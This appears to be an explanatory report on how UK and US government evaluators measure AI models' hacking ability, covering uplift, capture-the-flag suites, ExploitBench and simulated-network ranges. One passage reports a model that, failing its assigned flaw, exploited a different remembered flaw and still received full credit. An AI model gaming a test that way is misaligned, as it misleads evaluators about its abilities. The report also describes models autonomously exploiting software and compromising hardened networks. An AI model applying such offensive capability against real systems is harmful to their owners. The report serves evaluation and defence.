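# How government evaluators judge whether an AI model meaningfully helps cyber attackers

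## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and what "uplift" means

An AI model that can write and run software can also look for flaws in it, so governments have begun to test models for hacking ability and publish some of their findings. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Their evaluators concentrate on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. They ultimately want to know whether a model would meaningfully help somebody attack a computer system, which they cannot determine from a test score alone.

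### The testing bodies and their access

The British government set up AISI in 2023, and the institute has tested frontier AI systems since November of that year. It studied more than 30 in its first two years, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers voluntarily give it access to models before release. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft.

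The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, a change Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre published its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity.

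The centre announced the first of those agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with misuse. Safeguards interfere with testing because a model that refuses a hacking task hasn't shown whether it could do it. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so the published record may be only part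 of what the government knows.

It is unclear how secure the American centre is. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politics or deference to industry could mute the centre's findings, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it prominence and money. NIST nonetheless lists among the centre's output a draft on measuring uplift, released in late November, and an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released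 in August 2026.

Several other governments have joined in cyber testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 its members reported on their third joint exercise, which focused on testing agents, meaning AI systems that decide on the steps of a task and carry them out on their own using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but not the United States. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, AISI led those on cybersecurity, and the participants ran a mix of models on tasks from public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). According to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of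 Industry, the aim was to build better, shared ways of testing agents. The exercise is therefore more useful for learning how to run a cyber test than for judging which models would help an attacker.

### Capability, uplift and harm

People who discuss these tests publicly tend to treat three questions as one: what the model can do, how much that adds to what an attacker already has, and how much harm results.

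Capability is what a model can do in a test, whether or not anyone would use it for harm. One test evaluators use is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden string from a target system. This may require writing an exploit, a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. Another is a cyber range, a larger test in which the model must chain many steps into a whole attack on a simulated network. The score depends on the test setup as well as the model. Evaluators give the model a scaffold, software that provides tools and lets it act over many steps. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt and is a rough measure of computing effort. The work they put into getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation.

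Even a careful test of capability supports only a narrow claim. NIST warns evaluators that people often claim more for an AI system than the benchmark measured, such as describing accuracy on a set of mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". Hacking results are easy to overstate in the same way. Recovering hidden strings from purpose-built puzzles shows that a model can solve such puzzles, but judging whether it could get into a company's network requires separate evidence. When AISI's trends report came out, the British government's press release stated that the results showed what systems can do in controlled tests and were not an assessment of real-world risk.

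Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools and help available without it. It is a comparison, and one can write it as a subtraction:

uplift = what an attacker achieves with the model − what the same attacker achieves without it

The baseline is the quantity after the minus sign. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), use the same idea. They cover only "marginal risk", the additional or novel risk of misuse that a model introduces.

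A hypothetical example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a test has ten hacking tasks and a new model, working alone, solves six. A novice with a search engine can do only the easiest task but completes six with the model, an uplift of five tasks. A team of experienced intruders can already do nine, including the six the model solves, and still does nine with its help, so the uplift is zero. Now suppose anyone can already download an older model that solves five of those six tasks, including the easiest. The novice's baseline rises from one task to five, and the uplift from the new model falls to one task, although the new model's own score is six in all three cases.

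Counting only solved tasks can also hide a gain. The expert team might finish its nine tasks in a day instead of a week, or work on fifty targets at once, and the evaluator would still record no uplift. A statement about uplift is incomplete without the attacker, the baseline and what was measured.

AISI has published a measurement of this kind in biology. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. That odds ratio would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, or a 50% rate to about 82%. The result is good evidence that AI help made a difference on that written task. It doesn't show how much the newest model adds for someone who already uses last year's, because the comparison group had no AI model. An internet-only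 baseline also represents fewer real attackers as capable models spread.

Experiments like this one are human uplift studies, which measure how AI affects people's performance "relative to a status quo", as Paskov and colleagues put it, usually by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. The method is old, but researchers have not settled how to use it on fast-changing AI systems. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and identified methodological problems from the start of a study to its end. The American government's own advice is still a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

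Harm depends on more than uplift. Damage to public safety often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, according to the US guidelines, and a model may help with only some of them. An extortion gang, for example, has to choose a victim, get into the network, reach something valuable, make a credible threat and collect the money without being caught. If the gang's bottleneck is laundering the money, a model that halves the time needed to get in does not halve the time to a payout. Harm also depends on the attackers' motives and resources and on the defences they face. An evaluator could therefore measure a large uplift correctly without knowing how many more attacks would succeed.

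### Why cyber is hard to judge

These skills are useful to defenders as well as attackers. AISI's evaluators test, among other things, whether a model can find vulnerabilities in code or bypass cryptographic checks. A security team needs to do both to repair its own systems, and the score doesn't distinguish between attack and defence. Defenders get uplift too, so a more capable model could make a well-staffed organisation safer and a neglected one more exposed, depending largely on whether attackers or defenders use it first.

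Attackers have also long had scanning software, published exploits and criminal services for hire, and the US guidelines acknowledge that existing tools may suit malicious actors better than an AI model does. This makes the baseline high for professionals and low for beginners. The baseline also shifts over time, because each model released becomes part of the help available without the next one.

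How much a model helps an attacker also depends on how well the target is defended. An exploit that works on an unpatched server may be useless against a company that has recently updated its software and has staff watching the network. AISI's ranges so far lack active defenders and defensive tools, and the testers impose no penalty when a model sets off an alert. Success on these ranges is therefore reasonable evidence that a model could attack a poorly defended network, but weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended one. Evaluators cannot easily make the tests more realistic, because they may lack the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a determined attacker would have, and a fully realistic test could harm real people. They also cannot count on physical obstacles to slow attackers. For some weapons, controls on materials may affect the real risk more than any model does,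 but an intruder needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection.

### Open weights and the two errors

People can use a closed-weight model only through services its developer controls. If evaluators or customers discover that it helps attackers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. UK AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists real advantages of this: organisations can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it to stay the same until they change it, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. But once the weights are out, users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that run unmonitored.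 AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for highly cyber-capable models.

Evaluators don't need a developer's agreement to test an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. This helps explain why Chinese open-weight models feature so heavily in CAISI's published work. But the evaluation may come too late to influence the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and AISI published its comparison of that model with closed ones in July. By then, the finding could help defenders prepare but could not prevent the model's release.

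Many decisions about a model depend on whether it has reached a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which it should be treated differently, for example by restricting access. To show that a model falls below a threshold, its developer or an evaluator may offer an inability argument, a structured case that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. An evaluator can err by clearing a dangerous model or by flagging a harmless one.

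Weak elicitation makes a false clearance more likely. AISI acknowledges in its trends report that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of what models can do. It also says that in its work on open-weight models it did not pursue specific improvements that might have raised the scores. A more patient attacker could get more out of the same model. False alarms tend to come from tests that are too easy or too artificial. The US guidelines describe how a cheap early benchmark can make a model look dangerous when more rigorous and realistic testing does not support the concern. Acting on a false alarm can keep a useful tool from defenders, and developers may stop listening to officials who raise several.

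Underestimating a model's hacking ability and overestimating it do unequal harm, and the difference depends on how the model is released. A developer who learns that a closed model was wrongly cleared can still restrict it, but can't undo what attackers have already done with it. Open weights can't be recalled once released, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before releasing them than before releasing a closed model. Tests can also err in both directions at once. A test network without defenders makes the model look more capable than it is, while too little effort to draw out its abilities makes it look less capable, and evaluators have no reason to assume that these errors cancel out.

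## Tests of separate hacking skills

The simplest way to test a model's hacking ability is to give it one small problem at a time. Such tests are cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times, and they provide a long public record of how models have improved. However, the best models now solve nearly everything in several of the sets evaluators have relied on, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

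### How a capture-the-flag task works

Capture-the-flag tasks come from human competitions, which typically last one or two days (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025, *CTF Archive*). The organisers build a target, such as a small website or a compiled program, with a deliberate weakness. They hide a string, called the flag, where a contestant should be able to reach it only by exploiting that weakness. In an AI test, the model gets a description of the task, access to the target and a computer with standard tools. It runs commands, reads the results and keeps trying until it submits the flag or uses up its token budget.

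A program then checks whether the submitted string is correct. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) treats this as valuable in a benchmark, since nobody has to judge how good an answer is. Evaluators usually let the model attempt each task several times. If it recovers the flag in three out of ten attempts, its success rate on that task is 30%. Its score on a group of tasks is the average of its success rates on those tasks.

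This kind of scoring loses information. A model that finds the weakness and writes most of a working exploit gets zero, the same score as a model that never gets started. Because the flag doesn't show how the model got in, an unintended shortcut can also count as a success unless somebody checks the record of the attempt.

Competitions allow a direct comparison with people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite contests. In one of the hardest of 2025, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the humans and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. But the contest was timed, so the placing partly reflects the model's speed.

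### AISI's four tiers

AISI calls its self-contained problems "narrow" tasks. The suite had 95 of these tasks when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and 96 by July. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking weak cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that these tasks include writing exploits for various memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware.

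AISI sorts the tasks into tiers by the experience a person would typically need. For comparisons over time it uses a subset of 70.

| Tier | Cybersecurity experience | Examples of people at this level | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none, but a technical background | Data analyst, engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Opportunistic criminal, less-skilled hacker for hire | 25 |
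| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developer, security operations analyst | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran of both attack and defence | 8 |

The examples, most of which come from the glossary of UK AISI's trends report, link a score to kinds of attacker, which makes the tiers more useful than a bare percentage. But a tier describes the person normally needed for a task, so a model that solves an expert task does not necessarily have the rest of a ten-year veteran's knowledge. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete some that people find hard.

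The number of attempts and the token limit have varied, so scores on the easy and hard halves of the suite come from different conditions. In the results that accompany AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, older models made ten attempts at each non-expert and apprentice task, and models from GPT-5 onwards made five. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens. On practitioner and expert tasks, every model made five attempts with up to 50 million tokens.

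The subset also contains more easy tasks than hard ones. Forty-three of its 70 tasks are in the two easier tiers, so a model that solved all of those and no others would average 61%. Only eight tasks are expert-level, so a model that went from never solving one of them to always solving it would gain 12.5 points on its expert score. The subset still seems sound for broad comparisons. When UK AISI compared open-weight with closed-weight models in July 2026, it matched the same pairs of models whether it used the subset with 2.5 million tokens or the full suite with 50 million.

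### From beginner tasks to expert ones

Models' average success rate first passed 20% on non-expert tasks at the end of 2022, and on apprentice tasks two years later. In late 2023 it was still below 9% on apprentice tasks. By the third quarter of 2025 the best models had reached 50%, according to the trends report.

Britain's AISI and the US AI Safety Institute published results from their first joint tests of unreleased models in late 2024, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. No model completed an expert task in AISI's suite until the second quarter of 2025.

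A year later, in April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4%, and two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 50% in the same comparison.

That comparison also gave Mythos Preview 68.6% instead of 73%, and the reason is unclear. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of the model it tested did better on its cyber tests, so a newer version probably doesn't explain the lower score. All four percentages in the GPT-5.5 comparison match whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, which would be 21 expert tasks tried five times each. If so, Mythos Preview succeeded 72 times in the later comparison and, assuming the same number of attempts, 77 times in the earlier one. Repeating the runs, correcting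 a faulty task or slightly changing the suite could each produce a difference of five successes. GPT-5.5's 75 successes would fall between the two figures, so these results can't establish which model is better at expert tasks.

GPT-5.5's score has also risen. By July, OpenAI was reporting AISI results on expert-level tasks of 85.0% (±11.6 points) for GPT-5.5, nearly 14 points above its spring score, and 95.0% (±9.8) for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A different selection of tasks or different settings might explain the rise, so comparing models within one set of results is safer than tracking one model across publications. Even within the July results, the margins of error overlap, and GPT-5.6 Sol's range extends above 100%, a sign that the test has little room left to measure improvement.

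### CAISI's CTF-Archive

CAISI uses a larger set of flag tasks and makes it public. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI built the set, called CTF-Archive, from 285 difficult challenges on a teaching platform developed by Arizona State University. The challenges probably come from pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, an open collection from past competitions. The collection lets learners return to unsolved challenges that they would otherwise have to rebuild by hand, because competition organisers soon shut down their servers.

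The size of the set makes the scores more precise. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the challenges, Mythos Preview 65.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 48.4%, each with a standard error of about three points. (CAISI's results table calls the set "CTF Archive Diamond", but the scores probably cover all 285 tasks, because one attempt at each would give errors of that size.) Because the tasks are public, a model could score well partly from memory. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include old competition challenges and people's written solutions. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which should also make them harder to memorise, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

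The token limits differ too. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task, which count text the model writes more heavily than text it reads. The scores of about 70% from CAISI and AISI therefore match only by coincidence. However, both institutions place GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview close together and well ahead of the Opus models they tested, which is some reassurance.

### ExploitBench

Flag tasks give no credit for partial progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is designed to measure how far a model gets before it fails. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome and many other browsers. V8 is hard to exploit because it has several layers of protection. For each of these flaws, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit.

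The model receives the vulnerable version of the engine and the fix, which shows where the flaw is, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. A program then checks for 16 "capability flags", which here are milestones rather than hidden strings, ranging from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choosing. The checks use new random values each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

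The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts.

| What the model had to do | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gain a controlled foothold inside the engine's protective sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
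| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program's execution | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choosing | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight publicly available models used any of the flaws in this main test to run its own code, though GPT-5.5 did so once when Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's own command-line tool. Most of the public models could trigger many of the flaws but could not turn them into useful attacks. A benchmark that counts crashes as successes would not show this difference. Mythos Preview led the test, but its attempts cost $204 on average, against $51 for GPT-5.5.

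CAISI runs its own version of ExploitBench, which uses automatic prompts to keep the model going, and reports the percentage of available flags captured. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%. Mythos Preview clearly leads GPT-5.5 here but trails it slightly on CTF-Archive, so which of the two is better at hacking depends on the skill.

Percentages on ExploitBench are easy to misread. A model that ran the flawed code in all 41 cases without triggering any of the flaws would collect two of 16 flags each time and score 12.5%. Other organisations also calculate the score differently. OpenAI awards all 16 flags for a flaw if any of five attempts reaches the last stage, even if the model did not collect every flag. A model that reached the last stage with only 12 flags would score 75% for that flaw by a plain count and 100% under OpenAI's rule. Epoch AI, a research group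 that tracks AI progress, plots the average share of flags across attempts, which gives less credit for a success in only one attempt.

### How quickly ExploitBench filled up

Lee and Brumley's paper is dated 15 May 2026. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the company's new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on the benchmark while writing about a third as many tokens. On 1 September, when the benchmark was less than four months old, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 78.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

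OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result, because Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code. OpenAI gives full credit for running code, so the 100% score probably does not mean that Astra exploited all 41 assigned flaws.

To check, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% should not all be attributed to memory. OpenAI describes the new test as measuring how often a model runs its own code, doesn't mention credit for earlier stages, and warns that some of the 20 flaws may not let a model run its own code at all. The 300-turn limit also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% under looser limits. The new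 test still shows that Astra can exploit flaws it has not read about. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Refreshing a benchmark this way helps for a while, but last summer's flaws will be in the training data of later models, so evaluators will need to keep collecting new flaws.

### Scores near zero and near 100%

A test distinguishes two models when it contains tasks that one can solve and the other can't. If both solve every task, the evaluator learns that each is at least as good as the hardest task requires, but not how much better it is or which is more capable. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.

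AISI's narrow suite is nearly too easy to measure what the newest models can do. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task has to be before the models start to fail. AISI keeps the limit partly so that scores remain measurable and comparable with those of older models, but acknowledges that this understates what the newest ones can do.

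OpenAI has retired its in-house capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a test based on flaws in web applications, because its models had saturated both. New tests can also saturate almost immediately. On SRE-Bench, a new set of 262 reverse-engineering problems from privately developed programs, Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. It solved only 42.4% of ExploitGym, in which models must turn known flaws in several kinds of software into working exploits.

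Scores near zero are uninformative for a similar reason. If every model fails every task, an evaluator cannot tell a model that was one step short from one that could not start. If ExploitBench had scored only whether a model ran its own code, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 would both have scored zero in May. The intermediate flags show that Gemini was much closer to a working exploit, having gained a foothold inside the engine on 16 flaws, while Haiku did so on none.

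A score of zero on a small test is also weak evidence of safety. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, with one attempt at each, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. A much lower rate might be enough for an attacker who can easily try the same thing against hundreds of targets.

A high score is firmer evidence, as long as the model did not cheat or remember the answers. It shows that the model has the skill at the level the task requires, and further testing cannot change that. A developer can then no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that skill.

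### What isolated tasks leave out

The main reasons for using these tests are practical. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks yield 350 results for one model, enough to show roughly how capable it is and which skills it lacks. In AISI's July comparison, tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve reliably cost about $15 each, whereas one full run on a simulated network cost about $85. Automatic scoring also makes it easy to test a new model soon after it appears and compare it with earlier ones.

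AISI notes that even its expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion may require dozens of linked steps across several machines and last for days or weeks. A high score on single steps doesn't guarantee success on a long sequence, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. For example, a model that completes each of 20 necessary steps 95% of the time and cannot recover from a failure would finish the whole chain in only about 36% of attempts. Real attackers can often retry or find another route, so a failed step doesn't always end the attack.

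The evaluator also does part of the attacker's work by choosing the target and making sure it contains a weakness worth looking for. In ExploitBench, the fix also indicates where the weakness is. A real intruder has to decide whom to attack, which of thousands of systems to focus on, and when to give up on a dead end.

Most of these tasks also don't test whether a model can stay hidden. Evaluators can test this skill separately, and the results suggest that models are worse at it than at other hacking skills. According to the system card, Irregular, which also tests models for developers, found that Astra succeeded every time on its isolated challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation but averaged 52% on those in evasion.

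These omissions matter most when the attacker is a beginner who wants the model to do everything. An experienced intruder can choose the target, plan the attack and avoid detection without help, and may need a model only to write an exploit that would otherwise take weeks. For that attacker, a test of exploit writing alone measures the model's help fairly well.

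## Tests on simulated networks

In a cyber range, the model gets a goal and a starting point on a simulated network. It has to find the machines on the network, break into one, use what it learns to reach the next, and recover when something goes wrong. Between April and December 2026, AISI reported that models had completed three of its ranges. Two, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, were easier to attack than a well-run company's network would be. AISI had tried to secure the third, Zero Energy.

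### Why AISI built ranges

AISI has made its tests harder as models have improved. It began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and then built ranges to test whether models can combine separate skills to carry out a whole attack.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of end-to-end attack scenarios, reports that models often do well at writing code or analysing a network but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but these failures suggest the opposite, since such tests make a model that can do each part of an attack but can't combine them look more dangerous than it is. The tests could still understate the risk from a model that gets around its weak skills by finding another route.

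Experts build AISI's ranges by setting up machines and services with vulnerabilities that form a chain. The model starts with access to the network, so it skips getting in from outside, which is the first stage of many real intrusions. Because the designers know the chain, they can count how many steps a model completes and give it partial credit if it doesn't finish.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with about 20 machines across four subnets (sections of its network). The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data to study how computing effort affects scores. The model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into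 nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The designers planted a route to the database, and nobody defends the network.

In April 2026 AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

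Mythos Preview's lead came mostly from the three attempts it completed. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three complete ones account for 96 of those. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 averaged.

For an attacker who can try again, those attempts matter more than the average. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or lead them to close the route. The range has no such penalty, so its results are a better guide to what an attacker could do with free retries than with a single chance.

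Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model succeeds in three, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. AISI later reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview, but equally able models could easily differ by that much. AISI took the newer version's results as a sign that a model can improve notably between releases. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence for that, although the newer version also did better on Cooling Tower.

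AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had gained access to the network. Three complete attacks are enough to show that the model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network. AISI declined to say whether it could attack well-defended systems.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch reports that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. One success by another developer's model is enough to support that conclusion, so the small number of attempts hardly weakens it.

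The Last Ones soon became too easy for the best closed-weight models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The range can still distinguish between weaker models, and evaluators continue to use it to test open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the April tests. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, before the stage that would have tested its industrial skills, so AISI declined to report that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

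In any test made of linked steps, the score shows where the model stopped but not whether it has the skills needed after that point. A model could be excellent at the last ten steps of an attack and still score nothing for them because it failed at the step before. Evaluators can address this by starting some attempts further along the chain, which shows whether the model could do the later steps if somebody else did the earlier ones. This also resembles a real threat, since a criminal who is good at breaking into office networks may need help only with the industrial equipment behind them.

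AISI's caution proved justified in its later tests, when the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A developer would have been wrong to cite the April failure as evidence that the model could not attack industrial systems. The later success does not show that the model could damage a real plant, because this range also lacked active defenders.

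### How AISI designed Zero Energy

When AISI published the Mythos Preview results, it warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It planned to build hardened ranges, including some with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes results from the hardest range AISI has built so far.

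Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, according to Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government body that advises organisations on protecting their systems, reviewed the design.

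The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, each with its own system for controlling who can log in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, the systems sign or encrypt internal traffic, and security software on individual machines looks for attacks. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login details for it. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective and no internet access.

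The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route in Zero Energy. When designers plant the weaknesses, they know that a route exists and roughly what it involves, so a model that succeeds has shown that it can find and follow a kind of route they already understood. In Zero Energy, nobody knew beforehand whether an attacker could reach the goal. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. A success is more informative, because the model must have found something that the builders and reviewers had missed or had thought too difficult to exploit.

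### The Zero Energy results

AISI tested three OpenAI models, all released between July and November 2026. It tested a pre-release version of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

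An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The newer Astra model was nearly three times as fast as the older one and cost about 60% less. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones.

Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, rather than comparing human and AI attackers. A better comparison would be the time a skilled human team needs to reach the same goal on the same network.

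AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer, and it was especially struck by how the models succeeded. Both Astra models did what it calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This is AISI's judgement rather than a score, but it matters because defenders often prepare for known techniques, so a model that can develop new attacks should be harder to stop than one that can only repeat published ones.

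The repeated successes show that the models were reliable on this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate had been below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But the runs all took place on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other hardened networks the model could get through. One run on each of 12 different networks would have provided better evidence of that, but would have required building 11 more ranges.

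A single range can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose one obstacle in Zero Energy requires slightly more skill than GPT-5.6 Sol has, but no more than the Astra models have. GPT-5.6 Sol would always fail and the Astra models would always succeed, even though their abilities differed only modestly. Irregular's tests, which cover more varied tasks, found large but less extreme gains. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on its end-to-end scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On separate challenges using real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

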